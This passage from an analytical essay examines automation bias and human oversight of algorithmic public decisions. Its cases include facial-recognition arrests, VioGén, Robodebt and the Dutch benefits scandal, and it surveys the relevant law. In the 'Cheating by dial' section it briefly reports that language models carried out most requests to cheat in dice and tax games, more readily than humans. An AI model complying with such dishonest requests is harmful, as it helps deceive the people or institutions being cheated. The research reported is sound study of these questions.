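In June 2026, three months before Nick's story appeared, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) counted at least 15 people whom US police had arrested since 2019 because of false matches, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). The count includes only cases that became public, so the true number is probably higher. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the count without knowing how many searches police ran.

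Two of the 15 show why the checks that police carry out may not be independent of the match. Robert Dillon lived in Fort Myers, Florida, 300 miles from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach where a man had tried to lure a child away. WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026) reports that a police database flagged Dillon as a 93% match. That figure measures how alike two photographs are, not how likely Dillon was to be the man. Suppose a program gives such a score to one in a million pairs of different people. A search of 20 million faces will then flag about 20 innocent people, and if the culprit is not in the database, everyone it flags is innocent. The larger the database, the more closely the best wrong match is likely to resemble the culprit.

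Police then put Dillon's photograph in a line-up, and a restaurant employee picked it out. The ACLU, which represents him, argues that a false match makes this almost predictable, because the program selects someone who looks like the culprit, while police choose the other people in the line-up for their resemblance to that person. A witness who picks the most familiar face will tend to pick the false match. In the case of Jalil Richardson, whom police held for 86 days over a stolen car, police are known to have used only one other investigative technique, a photo line-up.

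Better evidence was available in Dillon's case. An employee had described the culprit as a regular customer, and licence plate readers had not recorded Dillon's car in the area. According to his complaint, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, the officer omitted important evidence in Dillon's favour from the warrant application. A judge reviewing such an application is a human in the loop, but can weigh only what the police include.

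Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* describes a similar case in Kentucky, where Detective Ryan Kilmer matched bank footage to a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who was at work in Nebraska when someone presented a suspicious cheque. In his sworn complaint, Kilmer wrote that he had found the photograph "using investigative tools". Agency laundering normally involves people using a machine to avoid responsibility, but Kilmer's wording concealed the machine's role, so whoever approved the warrant had no reason to ask how reliable the match was.

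In November 2026 a federal judge allowed Osorio's lawsuit to proceed. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that Kilmer was not immune from the suit at this stage. Kilmer may still win, because the judge took Osorio's allegations as true for this ruling. But if other courts follow it, detectives will find it harder to blame the software.

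Senior police officers often agree with the principle. T.K. Waters, the sheriff whose office ran the search that flagged Dillon, said he would probably kick a detective out of his office for offering a match as grounds for an arrest. Companies that sell AI to police also say officers must verify its output. In The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*, the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson objects that police have never before "started with an answer" and worked backwards. This overstates the novelty, since an anonymous tip can also give police a name to start from. But an informant may have seen something, and police can sometimes find and question them, whereas a match gives police only a resemblance.

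Rules can change how often police use facial recognition software. Detroit tightened its policy after a settlement in 2024, and its searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026).

### VioGén and the women it rated low

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police go through a questionnaire with her on topics such as his controlling behaviour and any money problems. VioGén, a program the Interior Ministry has run since 2007, turns the answers into a rating of the risk that he will harm her again. Police use the rating to decide how much protection she gets, and judges may consider it when she asks for a restraining order.

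Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) quotes a New York Times investigation on the case of Lobna Hemid, who went to the police in Madrid in 2022. VioGén, the risk assessment system, rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband spent that night in custody and was released the next day. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death and then killed himself.

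The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), which reprints the investigation, reports that since 2007 partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. A judicial review covered 98 of these killings, and in 55 of them the program had rated the woman's risk as negligible or low.

A program can rank danger correctly and still place most of the victims in its lower categories, so the 55 deaths do not prove that the ratings are worthless. Suppose it rates 90,000 women as low or negligible risk and 10,000 as higher risk, and 18 of the first group and 15 of the second are killed. A woman in the second group is more than seven times as likely to be killed, yet over half of the victims come from the first. In the ministry's figures, the share of women reporting further harm does at least rise with the rating, from 8% of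 those rated negligible risk to 14% of those rated low risk.

But 14% is one woman in seven, and the program cannot determine whether "low" is a fair word for that. Somebody chose the label and the threshold, as Johnson's argument suggests, and an officer who reads only the word may not think of one in seven. Some victims' organisations reject low ratings altogether. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, they argue that going to the police is itself dangerous because abusers take it as a challenge. They may be right, but police would still have to decide whom to protect first if they treated every case as urgent.

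Officers are allowed to raise the program's rating, but they leave it unchanged about 95% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show that they have stopped thinking, though it is often taken as evidence of it. How much they defer depends on how many ratings a careful officer under no pressure would change. Officers change about 50 in 1,000, which would mean very little deference if the careful officer would change 60, but a great deal if the number were 300. Juan Jose Medina, a criminologist, told the BBC that no studies have examined how police and courts use the tool (BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*). One judge said in the same article that the tool is only one element in her assessment, and that she sometimes protects women with negligible ratings and sometimes finds no danger to women with high ones.

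There is reason to suspect that some officers defer to the rating. Few have training in gender-based violence, according to AlgorithmWatch, and some rely on the result blindly. Their incentives may also favour keeping the rating. An officer who raises it commits scarce staff and has to justify doing so, while one who keeps it can blame the program if something goes wrong.

VioGén scores women for protection, not coercion, so it is not strictly a selection system. It can still displace judgement, as the rescue software can when it finds nothing in an area and the coordinator moves the teams elsewhere. Here the person in danger can tell the officer in person how frightened she is. But she can hardly dispute a rating she has never heard, and only 35% of the women interviewed by the auditing group Eticas had learned theirs (Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*).

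When a low rating proves wrong, it is also hard to find anyone who can answer for it. Gemma Galdon, who heads Eticas, says in The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) that without independent audits the ministry cannot credibly call a death after a low rating an exception. ABC News put the number of women killed at 274 and quotes Professor Juan José López-Ossorio's reply that the program must keep improving, and that all institutions need to improve together because risk varies over time. His advice is reasonable, but a bereaved family would still not know why the police sent their daughter home.

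### Robodebt: false debts from simple arithmetic

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and was meant to recover overpaid benefits going back to 2010, used income averaging, not machine learning. The welfare department took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department treated the difference as income the person had hidden.

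In an invented example, Mia earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and claims no benefits. She then loses her job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights, reports this truthfully and receives the full benefit. The scheme averages her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 for each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid by A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. She gets a demand for A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

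Income averaging works only for people whose income hardly changes, and people often claim benefits because their income has changed. Peter Whiteford, a professor of public policy who later analysed the scheme's data, noticed the problem in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that". The calculation was a simple division by 26, so opacity in the program does not explain why officials missed the mistake.

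Mia could contest the debt, but she would have to prove that she did not owe it, which often meant finding payslips and bank statements from years before. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the power to obtain these records itself. The department left the work to the person with the least time and money to do it, which reversed the burden of proof. Even if Mia succeeded, she would clear only her own debt, and the department could keep using the same formula for everyone else.

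The department wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000, according to The New Daily (2023). The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. A royal commission, Australia's most formal kind of public inquiry, then heard 115 witnesses, some of whom described how officials had ignored advice that the scheme might be illegal.

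The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her report of July 2023 (quoted in the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). She writes in her preface that she had expected to learn how such an unreliable method became government policy, and was startled by the many other ways in which the scheme failed the public (reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). Extracts in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) include her damning comments on the offices of the Information Commissioner and the Ombudsman, which were supposed to protect citizens.

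Matthias's responsibility gap does not fit Robodebt, because nothing in the scheme learned or acted unpredictably. People designed the formula, received warnings about it and kept using it. The commission could therefore establish who had known what, but only years after people had paid debts they did not owe. The scheme had lacked active responsibility, in Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's sense, because no official had to satisfy themselves that Mia owed the money before asking her for it.

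### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities looked for people who had received too much childcare benefit using a risk classification model, a program that learned from data and scored applications by how likely they were to be incorrect. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the system began in 2013 and treated dual nationality and low income as signs of risk.

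Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) says that the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Most came from low-income families, and people from ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. According to DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021), the risk model included the field "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" and gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch citizenship. Nationality has no bearing on whether a parent has entered the right number of childcare hours, so using it meant judging parents as members of a group, which they could not correct by filling in the form more carefully.

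A program that learns from past checks can make officials' judgement about whom to check look like a finding from the data. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 families, and each group makes 50 errors in total. Officials check 400 families in the first group and find 20 errors, then check 100 in the second and find 5. A program that learns from the errors found, without allowing for the number of checks, will rate the first group as four times as risky, and officials who follow it will check that group even more. Removing nationality from the data may not help, because other facts can stand in for it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives the example of a postal code.

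The parents could hardly contest the accusations because they did not know what had counted against them. According to the press report on the scandal, it is still unclear why one of them, Leysner, came under suspicion. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. This was a heavier political penalty than anyone faced in the other three cases, but a cabinet can resign without any minister explaining a particular accusation.

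The model was only partly to blame for the scandal. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls it a small but important and neglected part. The model picked out applications, but people decided what to do to the families. Dutch concern about such tools has continued, and in May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

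### The case for consistency

Supporters of these tools can fairly point to the limits of officials working without them. Police cannot compare one face with millions of photographs by eye, and a tired officer may misjudge the danger to the tenth woman he interviews that day. Officials also have prejudices, and two of them may treat identical cases differently, while a program produces the same result from the same facts.

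The evidence is best for VioGén. Medina describes a "postcode lottery" in which some Spanish courts grant restraining orders much more readily than others, so people without a common standard are inconsistent. By January 2020, about 600,000 cases had gone through the program, far more than a few specialists could assess. AlgorithmWatch considers its performance reasonable and reports that hardly anyone thinks women would be better off without it. The published research is fairly positive, though critics object that the people who evaluated VioGén also work on it with the government. But the differences between courts persist even though every court can see the same kind of rating, and without studies of how officials use the ratings, nobody knows how much more consistent they have made officials' decisions.

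Most of the known wrongful arrests based on facial recognition involve Black people, but Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that the top-ranked programs now show very small differences between demographic groups in US government tests. But a police department does not necessarily use a top-ranked program or a clear photograph, and a match still needs checking even if the program is unbiased.

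Robodebt shows the limits of consistency, since it applied one false assumption to everyone. Suppose officials decide 1,000 claims and get 5% wrong at random, which makes 50 errors. A program deciding the same claims makes only 20 errors, but all of them fall among the 40 claimants with irregular work. A department that looked only at the total would call this an improvement, even though half of those 40 people receive a wrong decision and may well receive another the next year.

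Errors that follow a pattern are at least easier to find and correct. A court can strike down a formula for everybody at once, and Amnesty could identify a yes-or-no field for citizenship in the Dutch model. An official who distrusts foreign names leaves no such record of it in the file. This may be the best argument for using software in public decisions, but it holds only if outsiders can examine the software early enough. The Dutch system had been running for about eight years when Amnesty published its analysis.

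## Whether human reviewers still judge for themselves

In most of the cases so far, from Gaza to the Dutch tax office, a human had the final say. Defenders of the software usually cite this, but it is a good defence only if that person would notice a wrong output and act on it.

As with VioGén, how often reviewers overrule a program is not enough to show whether they still judge for themselves. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and Ines and Karl each review all 100 and overturn ten.

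| | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overturned, out of 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Right recommendations overturned, out of 90 | 2 | 9 |
| Mistakes after the review | 4 | 18 |

Karl's choices are no better than random, and his employer would make fewer mistakes without him. To tell him apart from Ines, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong. People often don't know this outside a laboratory, so much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant the errors.

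### A robot that guessed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated drone strikes, run with 135 students in a laboratory and then with 423 US adults online. The researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a real strike so that they would take the task seriously. Participants then saw eight aerial photographs in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could be wrong, but they did not know that its opinions were random.

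When the robot disagreed, the students changed their identification in 58.3% of cases and the online participants in 67.3%. They reversed their decisions about firing at similar rates, 61.9% and 66.7%. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% among the students and from 65.0% to 41.3% among the online participants.

The participants still used some judgement. If the students had changed 58.3% of their answers regardless of whether those answers were right, their accuracy would have dropped to about 46%. Their accuracy was higher than that because they kept right answers more often than wrong ones. They were also less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally", which suggests that people may be harder to persuade when a machine's advice favours killing.

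Deferring to the robot was not plainly unreasonable either. Participants could not look at the symbol again, and they never learned whether their earlier answers had been right. A person who is right 72% of the time and believes that her adviser is right 85% of the time should follow the adviser whenever they disagree. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, but their mistake was to believe this without evidence. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot establish that people trust a machine more than they would trust a colleague.

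### Nine countries and West Point

A larger experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), did include human advisers. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aeroplane's features whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

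People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was random and there were only two options, so it contradicted their choice about half the time, which means they changed their answers in roughly 46% of disagreements. They did so most often for the human adviser when the advisers had been thoroughly tested, but most often for the AI when they were untested.

Experience with AI made a modest difference. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for those with somewhat more and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge. But they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so these figures measure all reliance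 on the AI, not only mistaken reliance. The drop to 16% also depends on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a 2025 repeat of the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the aeroplane against a guide, the estimated chance of following wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the others.

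The researchers suspect that the cadets' training helped, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aeroplanes correctly. The others managed 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the surveys were three years apart, and the earlier one took place mostly outside the United States.

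Kahn and colleagues also report that people rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the others', far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The number of rounds casts doubt on this result, which would otherwise be strong evidence that reviewers think for themselves, perhaps too much. They say they included only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in 44% of them, which makes about 519 rounds with advice, and the paper counts 516. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept her answer would then be counted as rejecting correct advice.

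### Why reviewers give way

Reviewers may accept a wrong output for several reasons, and the remedies differ.

One reason reviewers may stop judging for themselves is that the program has usually been right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people accept more errors from automation that is always highly accurate than from automation whose accuracy varies. In an invented example, a program makes 20 errors in 100 cases, and a wary reviewer catches 16 of them. An improved version makes only 5 errors, but the reviewer has seen it fail so rarely that she catches only one, so four errors get through with either version. Her trust in the program is reasonable overall, but it leads her to miss errors that the organisation relies on her to catch.

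Time pressure matters too, because checking takes longer than agreeing. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave people less time, hid more features and always came last, so the effect of time alone is unclear.

Whether people form their own answer before or after seeing the machine's may matter more. In the experiments with the robot and the aeroplanes, people committed to an answer before they heard the machine's, but an officer with a target list sees the machine's answer first. People tend to stay close to the first answer they encounter, which psychologists call anchoring. Anchoring favoured people's own views in the experiments, whereas it favours the program's when an officer starts with a list, so the experiments may underestimate how much reviewers defer at work. Holbrook and colleagues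 suggest making people think for a while before they see the advice, or showing it only if they ask. They cite a study in which such measures reduced overreliance, though its participants were planning healthy meals.

If an AI answers first, people may never form a view of their own. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberate thought. In three experiments, 1,372 people tried to solve puzzles adapted from a test in which the obvious answer is wrong. In one puzzle of this kind, a pen and a notebook cost €11 together, and the notebook costs €10 more than the pen. Most people first think the pen costs €1, but it costs 50 cents.

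According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people's accuracy rose and fell with the quality of the AI's answers. That alone does not prove cognitive surrender, since an accountant with a faulty calculator would also make more mistakes. The puzzles make the evidence stronger, because anyone who doubts an answer can check it in a few seconds by adding up the prices. Shaw himself describes the experiments as a clean demonstration, not a complete map of how people use AI, and adds that relying on AI often improves judgement.

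Reviewers can also judge for themselves and then act against their own judgement. Suppose an official is 70% sure that a program is wrong about a case. If she wrongly overrules it, she expects ten units of blame, because the decision was hers alone. If she wrongly follows it, she expects two, because anyone would have done the same. Her expected blame is therefore 0.3 × 10 = 3 units for overruling the program and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for following it. To minimise blame, she will follow a program that she thinks is probably wrong. This may partly explain why Spanish police leave about 95% of VioGén's ratings unchanged. Experiments with anonymous volunteers cannot detect this effect, and training the official to be sceptical would not remove it, since she already doubts the program. Her superiors would have to blame her less for mistakes she makes despite taking care. They could also blame her more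 for following the program, but that might only make her a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failures.

### Cheating by dial

People may also find it easier to do wrong through a machine because they feel further from the act. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with dice in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In their first experiment, 597 people in the United States saw ten rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by falsely reporting sixes. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others had to instruct a machine to report for them, in one of three ways.

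| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people found similar results among those who chose to delegate. To cheat with explicit rules, participants had to write down that, for example, a two should be reported as a six, while with the dial they could ask for profit without specifying any false report. Some of the gap might come from the dial's design, because six of its seven settings counted as dishonest, but Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the numbers reported.

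The experiment's participants gave instructions and did not check results, so it bears on the people who set up a selection system, not reviewers. A commander who would never order his officers to list more civilians may still ask for more targets or a lower threshold, and get the same list.

The vagueness of a request seems to matter more than whether it goes to a machine. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and in the dice game there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. In the dice game and a similar game about taxes, humans carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money, while four language models carried out roughly 60% to 95%. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and explicit prohibitions made them refuse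 more often. The human refusals support Asaro's concern for the ability to choose not to kill.

### Reviewers who resist

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a program's errors comes from a 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues. It examined real decisions by call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who choose which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A program gives them a risk score for each report, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The screeners rightly overrode the program in most of these cases. In particular, they still sent investigators to families whose risk it had underestimated. Their decisions also produced smaller disparities between racial and social groups than the program alone would have.

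These screeners resembled Ines more than Karl, partly because they had the caller's account as well as the score. They did not depend on the program to learn about the case. An officer who has only a score and a summary from the same software has much less information to check the score against.

Police officers can also resist AI recommendations, though not always for good reasons. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen presented 124 Dutch officers with three invented crimes. A mock AI system predicted the offender's escape routes and recommended one of two places to post officers. Participants trusted and followed the recommendation when it matched their professional intuition, and trusted it less when it did not. Explaining the recommendation made no difference.

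This result eases the worry that people will obey software blindly, but it also weakens the hope that software will correct their prejudices. If an officer accepts only the advice she agrees with, the program changes none of her decisions but may make her more confident in them. The result also weakens Baum and colleagues' case for explanations. In their example, a personnel manager named Herbert is supposed to use the program's reasons to reconsider his own view, which the Dutch officers did not do. However, the explanations in the experiment were deliberately short and simple, and the officers were deciding where to position themselves, not whether to accuse someone.

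People's resistance can also be selective. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked participants in the Netherlands to assess teachers with the help of a prediction that contradicted other evidence. They found no automation bias, since participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In a second experiment, the source again made no significant difference, but participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from an often negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the test with civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which would mean that reviewers' fairness depends partly on recent news.

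A biased reviewer of this kind can make a fair program's results unfair. Suppose the program wrongly predicts poor performance for 10 teachers in each of two groups. Reviewers correct eight of the errors in the majority group but only four in the minority group. This leaves six minority teachers with wrong predictions, three times as many as in the majority group.

Many people also distrust a machine's advice on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, participants who received a robot's advice often questioned its moral authority, and none mentioned following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." These self-reports are weak evidence of how people reason, but they fit with the other experiments. People seem to defer more readily on questions that look factual, such as which symbol a photograph carried. A list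 that marks a man as a "combatant" presents a partly moral judgement as a fact, so reviewers may be less suspicious of it than of open moral advice.

### Ben Green's objection

Rules that require a human to oversee a program assume that people can do the job. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that people mostly cannot, and that the rules therefore do harm. The rules make flawed systems seem legitimate, he says, because an agency can answer any complaint about a program by pointing to the official who checks it. They also shift responsibility to that official from the people who bought and built the program. Green would require an agency to justify using the program at all and to provide evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve it.

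For example, a city might reject a program that wrongly accuses 10% of the people it flags, then accept it on the promise that an official will review every accusation. If the officials catch a fifth of the errors, 8% of those flagged still face a false accusation. The review prevents some false accusations, but the promise of it led the city to accept most of the errors it had first refused to accept.

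Defenders of human review can answer that the evidence is too mixed to support Green's argument. The Allegheny screeners corrected wrong scores, the cadets followed wrong advice less often than other young people did, and the Dutch experiments found little blind trust. If an agency abolishes review because it works badly, the errors that reviewers do catch will go uncorrected. The demand for evidence may also be one-sided, since agencies seldom have to prove that officials decide well without software.

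A reviewer may also matter for reasons other than accuracy. A person who signs a decision can hear an objection and be asked for reasons, even if she rarely changes the result. But this helps only if she has reasons to give, unlike Zeiser's recruiter.

These answers are evidence that oversight can work, but Green's proposal does not assume that it never does. Allegheny County could have met his demand for evidence, because there were records of the scores, the errors and what the screeners did. The demand would be hardest to meet for a list of probable fighters, for the same reason that Heller's standard would be. An army that cannot learn which names were wrong should not offer its reviewers as a safeguard.

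### From the laboratory to real force

No one's life depended on the participants' decisions in these experiments, and people might be more careful when the stakes are higher. Soldiers also know more about targets than students do. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble how armies identify threats, and that researchers should test people with relevant expertise. Kahn and colleagues began to do this by testing cadets, but the cadets were sorting drawings of aeroplanes for a small amount of course credit.

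Other differences suggest that reviewers in a war would do worse. The experiments lasted minutes, whereas an officer may review names for weeks, tired and under pressure to approve more of them. The advice in the experiments was wrong about half the time, but real software is presumably right more often, so reviewers learn to trust it. Cadets could also compare an aeroplane with a guide, while officers have no guide to what a fighter out of uniform looks like.

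Military crews can trust automated systems too much or too little, and both errors have contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not believe it.

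Reviewers without automation bias may still defer to a program because their organisation tells them to. Kahn and colleagues point out that if commanders issue standing orders to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants, the error is the commanders'. They think early reports that Lavender reviews lasted seconds were probably wrong, and attribute what happened to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept. If so, teaching the officers about automation bias would have changed little. It would also have changed little if, as the officers say, the army had authorised them to adopt the lists without thorough checks.

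The laboratory results therefore show that people can defer to a worthless adviser even when they believe the matter is grave, but they do not provide a rate that applies to real strikes. An army could measure how often its own officers defer by adding invented files of civilians to a target list during exercises and counting how many the officers reject. It would also have to include files of real fighters, because otherwise an officer who rejected everyone would get a perfect score.

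## How laws, military rules and contracts separate assisting from deciding

Lawmakers mostly try to define how much a human must contribute before a decision counts as human. They seldom require anyone to measure how often reviewers defer to software. One case for comparing their definitions is Tom, a hypothetical reviewer who has the authority to reject any of a program's recommendations but approves them all without reading them.

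| Rule | Operative words | Effect of Tom's approval |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Probably none |
| EU AI Act, ban on crime prediction | "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" | None |
| California privacy rules | "substantially replace human decisionmaking" | None |
| New York City hiring law | "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | None if the score outweighs every other factor |
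| US Directive 3000.09 on weapons | "without further intervention by an operator" | The weapon probably does not count as autonomous |
| Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon | No fully autonomous weapons | The use is probably allowed |

Tom's signature changes little under the civilian rules, but under the military rules it is enough to make a machine's choice count as a human's. Civilian rules protect a job applicant against a careless reviewer. The rules on autonomous weapons give a man on a target list no equivalent protection, although the law of war still obliges commanders to verify their targets.

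### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The National Law Review describes it as a prohibition with exceptions, such as when the person consents or the processing is necessary for a contract. Even then, the person can contest the decision and demand that a human review it.

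Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a company cannot escape it just by having Tom sign everything. Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that fabricated human involvement does not count, and that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Tom has the authority, but his review is the kind of token gesture the guidelines reject.

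In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected another argument for avoiding the rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it a poor score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The law firm Noerr notes that this reading of "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation.

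Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning. If only the bank's final step counted as a decision, the score would be treated as preparation, and companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The bank also could not have explained the score, because SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling therefore places the duty to explain the score on the people who know how it was calculated. The woman in Vienna who lost a phone contract later relied on the same law to get an explanation.

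The court did not say how much reliance counts as "strongly". It relied on a finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". That finding does not show how much the scores influenced bank staff, who might have refused most of the same applicants without them. The same problem arises with the VioGén ratings, which Spanish police seldom change. A credit agency may not know whether bank staff would have made the same decisions without its scores. It could also ask its customers to promise not to rely heavily on the scores, and would then have little reason to check whether they keep the promise.

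A separate EU directive places a similar ban on fully automated decisions in police work. The US Department of Homeland Security has a comparable rule. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, its staff may not rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or denials of benefits. This would stop an officer from arresting someone on a facial recognition match alone. But an officer who also showed a witness a photo line-up could claim to have relied on two pieces of evidence, even if the witness picked the person the program had matched only because he looked like the culprit. A recent revision also lets the department's chief AI officer waive the rule, provided that the chief AI officer documents the reasons and the exception is otherwise lawful.

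### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk. One ban covers systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits. It does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

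"Solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR refers to whether a human takes part in the decision, while in the AI Act it refers to the evidence behind the prediction. A program that marks a man as a likely burglar based only on his age, address and phone use is therefore illegal under the AI Act, even if officers approve its output. But if a burglary has taken place and a witness saw his van outside, police may use software to help them assess whether he was involved.

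This is a better test than approval because it requires evidence about the person that exists before the software contributes anything. It would also meet part of Nagel's demand for a justification that refers to the individual. But developers may be able to avoid the ban by adding something besides a profile. COMPAS, the program in the Loomis case, relies largely on criminal history, so a similar European program would probably escape the ban and count as high-risk instead.

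The Act generally bars police from using live facial recognition in public places, but it lets them use it to search for missing persons, victims of abduction or trafficking, people who pose an imminent threat to life, and suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must normally authorise the search first. No decision with an adverse legal effect on someone may rest solely on the system's output.

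The rule forbids police from identifying everyone at a demonstration out of curiosity. It gives less protection to a woman whose violent husband reports her missing after she leaves him, because the exception for missing people covers her. The same cameras serve all these purposes, so the rule's protection depends on how carefully the authority examines the stated purpose. Looser rules apply when police search recorded footage later.

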